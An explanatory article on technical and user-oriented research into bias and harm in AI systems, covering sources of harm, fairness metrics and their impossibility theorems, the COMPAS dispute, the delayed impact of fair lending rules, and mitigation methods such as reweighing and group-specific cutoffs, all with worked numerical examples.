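# Technical and User-Oriented Approaches to Bias and Harm in AI Systems

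## What the two approaches study and where they came from

Researchers who study bias and harm in artificial intelligence (AI) ask whether systems that score, sort, describe or talk with people treat some of them worse than others, and what effects this has. They take two main approaches. In the technical approach, researchers look for bias in a system's data, model, tests or setting, measure it, and try to reduce it. In the user-oriented approach, they study what people perceive when they use a system or when a system judges them, and how its use affects them.

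Suppose a company uses a model to rank job applications, and 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply. An engineer who checks the system's logs, without speaking to any applicants, finds that it passed 200 of the men and 140 of the women on to an interview. The selection rates are 20% and 14%, so the women's rate is 0.70 times the men's. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a federal guideline that agencies will generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The women's rate falls below that threshold.

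One of the 860 women the system rejected had to record her video answers twice because the software kept getting her words wrong. The rejection came overnight, with no reason given and nobody to ask. She had given up a paid shift to apply, which the engineer's data doesn't record, and she has since stopped applying to large firms. She doesn't know how the other 1,999 applicants fared, so she can't tell whether the system treats women worse than men.

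The ratio can also fail to detect problems within the engineer's own field. Schwartz and colleagues point to disability law, where the usual complaint is that an assessment "screens out" a person who scores badly because of a disability. This can happen even when groups pass at equal rates.

### Bias, harm and the people concerned

Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or depicts people or groups, and it may or may not be unfair. A model that ranks licensed electricians above unlicensed ones for an electrician's job is biased by this definition, but few people would object to it. This neutral definition is practical because it lets researchers measure a difference before anyone has settled whether it is wrong. Many authors, however, call a difference a bias only if it is unfair. Hashky and Ragan (2026), in *A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological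 Approaches*, define bias as "systematic and unfair deviations" that put particular individuals or groups at a disadvantage. Others use the word in a technical sense that doesn't involve fairness. In one long-standing machine-learning usage, bias is whatever leads a program to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the training examples, and a program with no such preference could predict nothing. Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, found papers that treat bias as a statistical parameter to tune.

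Harm is a setback to a person or group, such as a lost job, a worse service or a demeaning portrayal. In *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) define it as the "adverse lived experiences" that result from a system's operation in the world. That definition fits the applicant with the lost shift, but it fits less well an applicant who loses an interview because a model ranked her last and never finds out. Bias and harm can also occur separately. For example, a system that deletes one application in fifty at random causes harm without bias.

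An AI system can affect people who have different relationships to it. A user operates the system or talks with it, like the recruiter in the example who reads the ranked list. A decision subject is someone the system helps to make a decision about, like the applicant, who may never see it. An applicant who answers a chatbot's screening questions is both. Other people have no dealings with the system but are represented in its output. If the company uses an image generator to make recruitment posters and every engineer in them is male, women engineers have a stake in the result even if they never applied for a job. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes similar distinctions for language models. It separates end users from indirect stakeholders, such as patients whose physician takes notes with a model, and from data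 subjects, whose writing on the web was used as training data, often without their knowledge. "User-oriented" is therefore a loose name, since much of the work it covers concerns decision subjects.

### Where harm can start

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) follows the AI life cycle, the stages of a system from data collection through training and testing to use. The final version, from 2021, names seven sources of harm, which it calls biases, and the hiring company could run into all seven.

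Historical bias exists before anyone collects data. Suppose the company's personnel records are complete and accurate, and they show that for thirty years almost all of its engineers were men. A model that learns from those records will link engineering with men. Representation bias arises in sampling, when the data contain too little about some of the people the company will use the system on. The company might train the model on applicants to its Boston office and then use it to rank applicants in Indianapolis, or its data might include so few applicants over sixty that the model learns little about them.

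Measurement bias comes from proxies, the recorded quantities that stand in for what a developer wants to know. The company wants to know who will be a good technician, but it only has supervisors' ratings. If supervisors at one site watch their staff more closely, they will record more mistakes, and their staff will look worse than equally careful workers elsewhere. Aggregation bias arises when a developer fits one model to groups for whom the same fact means different things. A two-year gap in a work history may point to trouble finding work for one applicant and to parental leave for another, but a single model may give both gaps the same weight.

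A developer's choices in training can widen differences already in the data, which Suresh and Guttag call learning bias. The company's engineers might compress the model to make it cheaper to run, for example. Compression preserves frequent patterns better than rare ones, so the model's predictions get worse for applicants with unusual careers. Evaluation bias arises in testing. If the engineers test the model on résumés from recent graduates, a high score doesn't show how well it handles applicants in their fifties. The paper's example is face analysis, where dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common test sets, so a model could perform badly on them and still score well overall. Deployment bias is a mismatch between a model's purpose and its use. The company built its ranking to help recruiters read applications in a sensible order, but busy recruiters interview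 the top ten and never open the rest.

Suresh and Guttag use two invented cases to show why these distinctions matter. A medical researcher's model misses heart attacks in women more often than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, and it improves. A co-worker who is hiring laboratory technicians finds that his model rates women as less suitable. He adds many more women to the data, but the model's ratings don't change.

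The explanation is clearer in the notation the authors use, which treats the whole process as a chain of functions:

- *s* draws the sample from the target population.
- *r* and *t* turn what the developer cares about (*X*, say an applicant's skills, and *Y*, true suitability) into what the data contain (*X′*, the words of a résumé, and *Y′*, a rating).
- *f* is the model, which learns to predict *Y′* from *X′*.
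- *k* computes the test scores.
- *h* turns the model's output, together with outside circumstances, into a decision.

Collecting more data changes only *s*. This helped the heart-attack model, whose fault was in *s*. It did not help the technician model, because its labels were human ratings biased against women, which is a fault in *t*, and each new résumé came with the same kind of rating. Deployment bias lies in *h*, which institutions and human decision-makers usually determine, and a developer may have little control over it.

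The scheme is good for reasoning about a fault that somebody already suspects, but less helpful for finding one. True suitability, *Y*, is not in the company's data, so the engineer cannot tell from the data alone whether women's lower ratings reflect the supervisors or the work. Suresh and Guttag say that the seven categories overlap, and they decline to give a checklist of remedies.

### What the harm consists of

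By contrast, Shelby and colleagues started with harms. They collected 172 articles and frameworks on algorithmic systems, noted every harm described in them, and grouped the results into five types.

Representational harms are portrayals that reinforce an unjust ranking of social groups by stereotyping them, demeaning them or leaving them out. Shelby and colleagues give an example relevant to job interviews, an image search for "unprofessional hairstyles" that disproportionately returned pictures of Black women. Allocative harms are losses of opportunities, resources or money, as when a system that matches employers with candidates ranks men's résumés first. Quality-of-service harms occur when a system works less well for some groups. Shelby and colleagues cite speech recognition with a word error rate of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers, and they mention job application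 videos as a case where poor service can lead to a lost opportunity. Speakers may also have to change how they talk before the system understands them, and they count this extra labor as a separate harm.

Interpersonal harms are damage to a person's relationships, privacy, well-being or control over her own affairs. For example, an applicant who cannot contest a score has lost some of that control. Societal harms build up across many decisions. If most employers in a trade used the same ranking system, the people it ranks low could be shut out of the whole trade, even if no single employer had done anything unusual.

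The reviewers' method partly determined which harms are on this list. They used "allocative harm" and "representational harm" as search terms, so those two types were bound to appear. They also say that their sample leaves out community advocacy and leans towards Eurocentric views. The list covers harms that computing researchers have written about and doesn't measure how common each one is.

Suresh and Guttag classify the causes of harm, while Shelby and colleagues classify the harms themselves. The two lists don't match item for item, because one cause can lead to several harms and one harm can have several possible causes. If the training data has too few recordings of a dialect (representation bias), an applicant who speaks it can spend an evening on repeated attempts, feel that the company does not want people like her, and be rejected. Her rejection could also come from the supervisors'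 ratings or from a recruiter who stopped reading at the tenth name. An engineer therefore can't tell which harms are gone just by removing one cause, and an applicant who describes a harm exactly may not know what caused it.

### How the division came about

Both concerns predate current AI systems. In 1984 Raj Jain and colleagues published a "fairness index", a formula for measuring how evenly a shared computer system divides a resource among its users. In the same decade, critics such as Langdon Winner, Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores wrote about how automation affects the people around it. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum brought the two concerns together in *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996). They counted a system as biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly, and they sorted bias by origin. Preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical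 bias from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises once people use the system in a real setting. Suresh and Guttag note that their own category of historical bias may correspond to preexisting bias.

Friedman and Nissenbaum's 1996 terms do not correspond exactly to today's approaches. *A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (2018) argues that statistical methods have worked reasonably well for preexisting bias, because it leaves traces in a dataset, but that addressing technical and emergent bias requires looking closely at the field of application and at how people use the algorithm there. So "technical bias" in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense is partly a subject for research on users.

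In 2022, Schwartz and colleagues wrote that efforts against harmful bias still focused on computational factors, such as whether a dataset is representative. Alongside statistical bias, they identified systemic bias, which comes from the ordinary procedures of institutions, and human bias, which comes from the mental shortcuts of the people who build and use a system. They called for a socio-technical approach, which examines a system together with the people and organizations around it. Their version of the life cycle therefore begins before there is any data, when someone decides that a problem needs AI. They did not think putting a person in charge would solve the problem of bias, because human biases are mostly unconscious and awareness does little to control them. Their document is voluntary guidance.

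Research on reducing bias is partly divided by venue and method. Hashky and Ragan searched seven conferences and narrowed 833 records to 100 papers from 2018 to 2024, each of which proposed a way to reduce bias. Machine-learning venues published 73% of the papers that aimed at robustness, meaning steady performance across populations and conditions. Venues in human-computer interaction, the field that studies how people use computers, published 60% of the papers that aimed at fairness. Seventy-two papers proposed an algorithmic remedy, and all but one of these developed it through experiments on datasets. The most common test data were a table of census records, a set of criminal-justice records and a file of German credit applicants. Only four of the 100 papers looked closely at what end users can do about bias, and only two tested a remedy in real use.

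The venue figures depend heavily on how Hashky and Ragan classify FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They count it among the human-computer interaction venues, where it supplied 32 of the 50 papers, though 62% of FAccT's papers were algorithmic. Moving FAccT to the other group would leave only 18 papers in this one and change the 60% figure a great deal. The review also excluded papers that only detect or audit bias, so its sample can show how rarely the inventors of a remedy test it in real use, but not how often anyone studies a system in real use.

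Two other reviews support the same conclusion using different methods. Shelby and colleagues found that machine-learning papers often mention harm as a reason for the work but less often study it. Research on human-computer interaction often focuses on harm, though it may cover only one type. Jarrahi and colleagues ran a topic model, a program that groups texts by the words they share, on the abstracts of 6,520 AI articles about bias. Three of the 18 resulting topics were social and ethical, and the team saw both a technical and a sociotechnical conception of bias across the whole set. Their search term was "bias", which would also match papers that use the word in its harmless statistical sense, and the number of topics does not show how many papers were about each. Even so, the two approaches differ, more clearly in the evidence researchers collect than in the conferences where they publish.

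Within the user-oriented approach, perceptions and consequences need separate evidence. Researchers usually measure perceived fairness on a rating scale. If the hiring company adds a courteous explanation to its rejection letters, applicants may well rate the process as fairer even though the same women miss out on interviews. If the engineers correct the ranking so that 200 women reach an interview instead of 140, the ratings may not change, because applicants see only their own letters. To measure consequences, a researcher needs records of interviews, pay or hours spent. Perceptions can still have consequences. The applicant who gave up on large firms did so because of what she believed about the system, and she may lose later jobs over it even if her belief was mistaken.

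## What mathematical results settle about fairness

The engineer in the hiring example compared the shares of men and women who got an interview. With a record of which applicants were suitable, the engineer could have made several other comparisons. Each comparison uses a fairness metric, a formula that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups or between similar individuals. Researchers have proved that a system usually can't satisfy several of the popular metrics at once, and they have worked out when it can. The proofs hold for every system that meets their stated assumptions.

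### The main metrics

In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group (*a* or *b*), *Y* is the true outcome (1 if the person has it, 0 if not), and *Ŷ* is the system's yes-or-no prediction. The vertical bar (|) means "among people with".

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

This means that the same share of each group gets a positive prediction. The four-fifths guideline is a loose version of this. Because *Y* does not appear in the formula, an engineer can check the criterion from selection records alone, but a company could also satisfy it by interviewing the best men and a random selection of women.

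Two metrics compare errors:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*)

P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*)

The upper line requires equal false positive rates (FPR), which means that people without the outcome are equally likely to get a mistaken positive prediction in both groups. The lower line requires equal false negative rates (FNR), or miss rates, which means that the system misses the same share of people with the outcome in both groups.

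Equal precision starts from the prediction instead of the truth:

P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *Ŷ* = 1, *G* = *b*)

Equal precision, also called equal positive predictive value (PPV), means that a positive prediction is right equally often in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, distinguishes it from calibration, which requires that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in both groups. Calibration guarantees equal precision when the score has only two values, but with more values, precision above a cutoff can still differ because the people above it may have higher scores in one group than in the other.

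Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, does not mention groups:

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*x′*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *M*(*x*) stands for the chances of each decision for a person with features *x*, *D* measures how far apart two people's chances are, and *d* measures how different the two people are. The condition requires similar people to have similar chances. Edenberg and Wood (2023) explain in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias* that *d* has to define similarity for the particular task, so someone must decide, for example, whether a two-year gap in a work history makes two applicants different.

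Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017:

P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←*a*</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*<sub>*G*←*b*</sub> = *y* | *X* = *x*, *G* = *a*)

The subscript *G*←*b* means "if the person's group had been *b*". The formula means that an applicant's prediction would have been the same if she had belonged to the other group and everything in her record that depends on her group had changed too. Checking this requires a causal model, because her file doesn't show whether she would have had the two-year gap if she had been a man.

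### Why equal precision and equal error rates conflict

Chouldechova studied tools that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Suppose such a tool labels some defendants high-risk. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p* (the share who truly reoffend), *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly labels *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. If a share PPV of all high-risk labels is right, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong labels for every right one. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

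FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same precision and the same miss rate, the last two factors are the same for both. Their false positive rates must then differ whenever their base rates do. Here are the counts for two groups of 1,000 defendants, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
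| Reoffend, high-risk label | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffend, low-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Do not reoffend, high-risk label | 100 | 40 |
| Do not reoffend, low-risk label | 400 | 760 |
| Precision | 400/500 = 0.8 | 160/200 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 100/500 = 20% | 40/800 = 5% |

A person in group A who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be labeled high-risk as a person in group B who will not reoffend. Group A has more correct high-risk labels than group B. Because precision is the same in both groups, group A also has more incorrect high-risk labels, and these are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

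The designers could remove this difference, but only by giving up something else. If they keep precision at 0.8 and lower group A's false positive rate to 5%, the tool can wrongly label only 25 people in group A as high-risk. It can then correctly label only 100, so it misses 400 of the 500 who reoffend. If they instead let group B's false positive rate rise to 20%, both error rates are equal across the groups, but 160 of the 320 high-risk labels in group B are wrong, so precision there falls to 0.5. The one exception is a tool that never wrongly labels anyone as high-risk, because its precision is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, whatever the base rates.

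Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate a probability. They set three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
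- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, give a short proof that uses only averages. Let *m*₁ be the average score of people who have the outcome and *m*₀ the average score of people who do not. By the balance conditions, these are the same in both groups. By calibration, each group's overall average score equals its base rate. With base rates of 50% and 20%, this gives two equations:

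0.5*m*₁ + 0.5*m*₀ = 0.5

0.2*m*₁ + 0.8*m*₀ = 0.2

The only solution is *m*₁ = 1 and *m*₀ = 0. Since no score can be above 1 or below 0, everyone who has the outcome must score exactly 1 and everyone else exactly 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and would have many solutions. One is to give everyone the base rate as a score, which meets all three fairness conditions but is useless for telling people apart.

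The theorem holds for any method of scoring. Kleinberg and colleagues note that it applies equally to human decision-makers, so replacing a risk tool with a judge's own estimates would not avoid the conflict.

Demographic parity also conflicts with other fairness criteria when base rates differ. Smola and Smola prove that, in this case, if a score has the same distribution in both groups, a given value can't always correspond to the same probability of the outcome in both. If the score has the same distribution and equal error rates at every cutoff, it carries no information about the outcome.

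One theorem applies even when two groups have equal base rates. If the groups' data differ in any way, a system can pass every test on a finite list of group comparisons and still fail some other test. This is a good reason not to treat a completed checklist as proof of fairness. But under the theorem, any difference in the data counts as a possible violation, and many differences are harmless, such as one group's résumés being slightly longer.

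### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that gives US courts a score from 1 to 10 for a defendant's risk of reoffending. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores with defendants' records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants had received a higher-risk rating. Among those who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants had received a low-risk rating.

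In its *Response to ProPublica*, the developer, Northpointe, rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It relied on equal precision, meaning that a high-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race. Figures in ProPublica's article support this. The article reported that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending for 59% of white and 63% of Black defendants, and the 59% matches the precision Chouldechova calculated for white defendants.

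Chouldechova checked both claims on the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found both correct. COMPAS had roughly equal precision at any cutoff of 4 or higher, and unequal error rates at every cutoff. The recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable. For white defendants, the identity gives a false positive rate of 0.39/0.61 × 0.409/0.591 × 0.52, or 23%, which matches the rate ProPublica published. Chouldechova also calculated that lowering the Black false positive rate to the white one, while holding precision at the white level, would require the tool to miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

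Longer criminal records explain only part of the imbalance. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a high-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offenses and the severity of the charge, the odds were still 1.72 times as high.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year dataset, which put the overall rate of reoffending at 45.1% instead of 36.2%. Correcting the error changes the precision figures Northpointe relied on, but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates behind ProPublica's main finding.

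### Approximate fairness

In practice, few people would insist that two rates be exactly equal. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that gaps of two, five or even ten percentage points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They went through combinations of error rates and precision in steps of one point and counted how many stayed within a given tolerance. With a tolerance of five points for each metric, many did as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart, and more did when the model was more accurate.

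The earlier example shows how this can work even with base rates 30 points apart. Suppose a better tool still misses 20% of reoffenders in each group but wrongly labels only 22 people in group A and 17 in group B as high-risk. Precision is then 94.8% in group A and 90.4% in group B, and the false positive rates are 4.4% and 2.1%. Every gap between the groups is under five percentage points. But people who will not reoffend are still about twice as likely to be labeled high-risk in group A as in group B, roughly the ratio ProPublica objected to. Whether the tool passes therefore depends on whether the test uses the difference between the rates or their ratio.

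Bell and colleagues also tested whether any selection of people could meet the relaxed criteria in 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets, when 30% of those selected were errors. For employment, with base rates of 44% for women and 49% for men, selections of every size could meet them. For a Ukrainian school exam in German, with base rates of 27% for rural and 9% for urban students, no selection could. The same was true of the exam in Ukrainian, even though the base rates for girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points, so a small gap does not guarantee that the criteria can be met. Because the search used the true outcomes, finding an acceptable selection does not show that a model could find it from the information available beforehand.

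These findings are compatible with the theorems. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a score nearly meets their three conditions, either the groups' base rates must be nearly equal or the score's predictions must be nearly perfect. But when the tolerance is loose, the data can still be far from both cases. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) likewise shows that the impossibility weakens smoothly as the constraints loosen.

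Smola and Smola give a lower bound on how far a tool must depart from demographic parity and equal error rates, taken together. The gap in selection rates between groups plus the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates must be at least the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the tool's true and false positive rates. That difference measures how informative the tool is. If it is 60 points and the base rates are 30 points apart, the gaps must add up to at least 18 points. A less informative tool could have smaller gaps.

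### When a fair rule lowers later scores

All of these metrics describe a system at one moment. Chouldechova began to address consequences by assuming that a high-risk label leads to a longer sentence. Among people who do not reoffend, the groups' average sentences then differ by the extra time multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. With the example's rates of 20% and 5% and an extra 12 months, the difference is 1.8 months.

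Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, asked what happens to the people a decision favors. In their model, a bank lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a cutoff, and it can set a different cutoff for each of two groups. An applicant repays with probability *ρ*, which rises with the score. Repayment raises the borrower's score by 75 points and default lowers it by 150, so the expected change is

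Δ = 75*ρ* − 150(1 − *ρ*)

This is positive only if *ρ* is above two-thirds. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only when *ρ* is above 0.8. A bank that maximizes profit therefore stops lending well before loans start to lower borrowers' expected scores.

Suppose a regulator requires demographic parity. The bank must lend to the same share of both groups, but a larger share of the advantaged group is above the bank's break-even point. If the disadvantaged group is small, the cheapest way to comply is to leave lending to the larger group almost unchanged and lower the cutoff for the smaller one. Say the bank was lending to 100 people in the smaller group, each with an 80% chance of repaying. Their scores rise by 30 points on average, or 3,000 in total. To match the other group's rate, the bank lends to 100 more people, each with a 50% chance of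 repaying. Their scores fall by 37.5 points on average, or 3,750 in total. The smaller group therefore loses 750 points overall, whereas it would have gained 3,000 without the rule.

Liu and colleagues ran this model on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with Black and white borrowers as the two groups. When a default cost the bank four times its profit on a repaid loan, demographic parity lowered the average score of the Black group. Maximizing profit did not, and neither did a rule requiring the bank to lend to the same share of those who would repay in each group. When a default cost ten times the profit, none of the rules lowered the average. Liu and colleagues also proved that either fairness rule can raise or lower a group's average score, depending on the score distributions, the group's size and the bank's costs, so satisfying one does not guarantee that the group benefits.

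The result depends on a model that covers a single round of lending, assumes that a rejection doesn't affect an applicant's score, and measures outcomes only by the average credit score, though a borrower may value the car or the training that the loan paid for. The model also assumes that the bank estimates repayment correctly. If the bank underestimates how likely the disadvantaged group is to repay, it lends that group too little to begin with, and a fairness rule is more likely to help.

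Liu and colleagues suggest maximizing the group's expected score directly, while limiting the bank's lost profit. This requires knowing how loans change scores. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) offers a method that works without that knowledge, as long as someone can observe and measure the later effects.

The later effects can also favor a fairer rule. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) compares lending rules by their costs after borrowers' scores have changed. The kind of fairness it considers reduces the burden on the worse-off group without lowering anyone's acceptance rate. Giving this fairness enough weight lowers the later costs for both sides if a disadvantaged applicant at the bank's break-even point would be less costly to the bank after a loan than after a rejection.

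If the bank measures its loss by prediction errors, rejecting someone counts as an error only if that person would have repaid. The bank's error rate can therefore fall because applicants have become less able to repay, and an engineer who looked only at that rate would mistake the change for progress.

### Choosing a criterion

No theorem settles which side was right about COMPAS, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly don't recommend how to resolve such conflicts. The choice depends partly on whom each kind of mistake harms. If a high-risk label means a longer sentence, a false positive harms the defendant. If courts use risk scores to decide who gets help staying out of trouble, a false positive may give someone a service they didn't strictly need, while a false negative withholds help from someone who needs it. Smola and Smola suggest that the most important criterion may be equal error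 rates for criminal justice and equal selection rates for hiring, but that is a judgment about those settings, not part of their proof. The people affected may want something else. Participants in a study by Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, did not equate fairness with simple statistical parity.

The proofs also take the recorded outcomes as given. Chouldechova points out that for COMPAS, *Y* is a new arrest, not a new offense. Suppose 400 people in group B had reoffended and the police had arrested only half of them. The records would show the same 20% base rate, and the arithmetic in the table would still be correct.

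## Experiments that reduce bias in data and models

An engineer who has chosen a fairness metric still has to improve the system's score on it. Researchers call a change made for this purpose mitigation. Mitigation can change the training data, the training procedure, the model's outputs or the way people use the system.

Researchers usually test a change meant to reduce bias with a controlled comparison. They build a system twice from the same records, once with the change and once without, and score both versions on records they held back for testing. Since the versions differ only in that change, a difference in the metric that is too large for chance shows that the change caused it. Other researchers can easily repeat the test, but it measures only the metric, so it doesn't show whether any applicant or borrower was better off.

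### Reweighing the training data

Deleting the column that records sex can leave a model favoring men about as much as before. The inventors of a method called reweighing showed this in 2012 with 48,842 US census records. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of simple questions, to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share of men predicted to have a high income was 16.5 percentage points higher than the share of women. Without the sex column, the gap was 16.7 points, because other columns, such as occupation and whether a person was a husband or a wife, contained much the same information.

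Reweighing leaves every record as it is but changes how much each one counts in training:

weight = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have a given group and label if group and label were unrelated, and the bottom is the share that actually has both. Suppose the hiring company trains its model on 1,000 past recruits, and supervisors gave good ratings to 300 of the 600 men and 100 of the 400 women.

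| Group and rating | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, good | 300 | 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |
| Men, poor | 300 | 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 1.2 | 360 |
| Women, good | 100 | 0.4 × 0.4 / 0.1 = 1.6 | 160 |
| Women, poor | 300 | 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.3 = 0.8 | 240 |

Before weighting, 50% of the men and 25% of the women had good ratings. After weighting, the figure is 40% for both. In training, a mistake about a well-rated woman counts twice as much as one about a well-rated man.

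As in Suresh and Guttag's technician example, more ratings from the same supervisors would not have closed this gap. Reweighing closes it but can't identify which of the 300 poorly rated women the supervisors misjudged, so all 300 stay in the data as examples of poor recruits, each with slightly less weight.

According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of standard information sheets on mitigation methods, reweighing is useful only for models that can use weights. For other models, duplicating some records and dropping others can have a similar effect. The inventors of reweighing tried a version that duplicates and drops borderline cases first. On the census data, it cut the decision tree's gap from 16.5 to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.05% to 84.3%. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been about 76% accurate, so the model lost nearly a fifth of its advantage over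 that simple guess.

Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels. If the company's supervisors underrated women, a model that corrects for this will match their ratings less often and seem less accurate. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) argues that lower accuracy may be desirable if the original accuracy came from past discriminatory decisions. This argument works for supervisors' ratings but is harder to apply to the census experiment, where the label was a person's recorded income.

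Balanced training data also doesn't guarantee a balanced model. An experiment in *An exploration of algorithmic discrimination in data and classification* (2018) compared four datasets with the classifiers trained on them, and the dataset with the lowest discrimination score produced the classifiers with the highest. Four datasets are too few to support the paper's conclusion that discrimination in data and discrimination in classifiers are independent, but the two could differ. For example, if the company's reweighted records contain a lot of useful information about men and very little about women, the model will give some men high scores and others low ones. It will give every woman a score close to the 40% average, so a cutoff of 50% will exclude all women.

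### Adding a constraint to training

Training normally adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, added a fairness metric to this goal. In simplified form, their method minimizes

error + λ × (gap − allowed gap)

Here λ is the penalty on any gap larger than the engineer allows. If the penalty is too low, the gap remains, and if it is too high, the model loses accuracy unnecessarily. The algorithm therefore adjusts the penalties in rounds. In each round, it trains a model with the current penalties, checks which groups' rates are still outside the limit, and raises the penalties for those groups. The final system is a mixture of the models from all the rounds.

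Suppose the company wants equal selection rates, 60% of its applicants are men, and the penalty on the men's rate has reached 0.12. The paper's formula then adds 0.12/0.6 − 0.12 = 0.08 to the loss from interviewing a man and subtracts 0.12 from the loss from interviewing a woman. If a wrong prediction has a loss of 1, the expected loss is lowest when the company interviews men whose chance of being suitable is above 54% and women whose chance is above 44%. A model without access to applicants' sex can still respond to these adjustments by relying less on features that favor men.

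Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on the US census records, ProPublica's COMPAS data, the bar exam results of 20,649 law students, and 60,420 Dutch census records that show who had a prestigious occupation. They trained on three-quarters of each dataset and tested on the rest. Almost all the methods they compared greatly reduced or removed the disparity with little loss of accuracy, but reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Adjusting the outputs after training brought the disparity close to zero, but sometimes caused more errors than the training constraint did for the same result.

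The Dutch data were an exception, with the largest relative increase in errors, probably because there was more bias to correct. In the 2012 experiments, a decision tree trained on the Dutch records favored men by 35 points, about twice the gap in the US data.

The method also comes with a proof that results on the training data will roughly hold in the population the data came from. For most kinds of models, the margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a group with 100 records has a margin about ten times as wide as a group with 10,000. The guarantee is therefore weakest for small minorities.

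Some drawbacks don't appear in the error rate. The developer has to know each person's group during training, and a company may not have recorded it. Because the final system picks at random from a mixture of models, the same application could pass on one run and fail on the next. Agarwal and colleagues offer a version that produces a single fixed model, but that model may be less accurate or slightly exceed the allowed gap, and this version becomes impractical with more than a few groups.

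### Setting a separate cutoff for each group

An engineer who can't retrain a model can still change how the company uses the model's scores. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt and colleagues (2016) did this with the 301,536 credit scores that Liu and colleagues later used. They counted people as defaulting if they left any debt unpaid for at least 90 days during the next 18 to 24 months. They assumed that a lender profits from a group of borrowers only if more than 82% of them do not default.

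Their main criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal miss rates, so people who would repay have the same chance of a loan in every group. Suppose a cutoff of 650 accepts 75% of future repayers in group A but only 45% in group B, and that group B reaches 75% at a cutoff of 550. Using 650 for group A and 550 for group B then satisfies the criterion. So does using 700 and 600, if each accepts 60% of that group's repayers. The lender chooses the most profitable of all such pairs.

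A stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires people who would default to have the same chance of a loan in every group. One cutoff per group usually can't equalize both rates, so Hardt and colleagues used two. Everyone above the upper cutoff gets a loan, and those between the two get one with some probability.

| Lending rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| Most profitable cutoff for each group | 100% |
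| One cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

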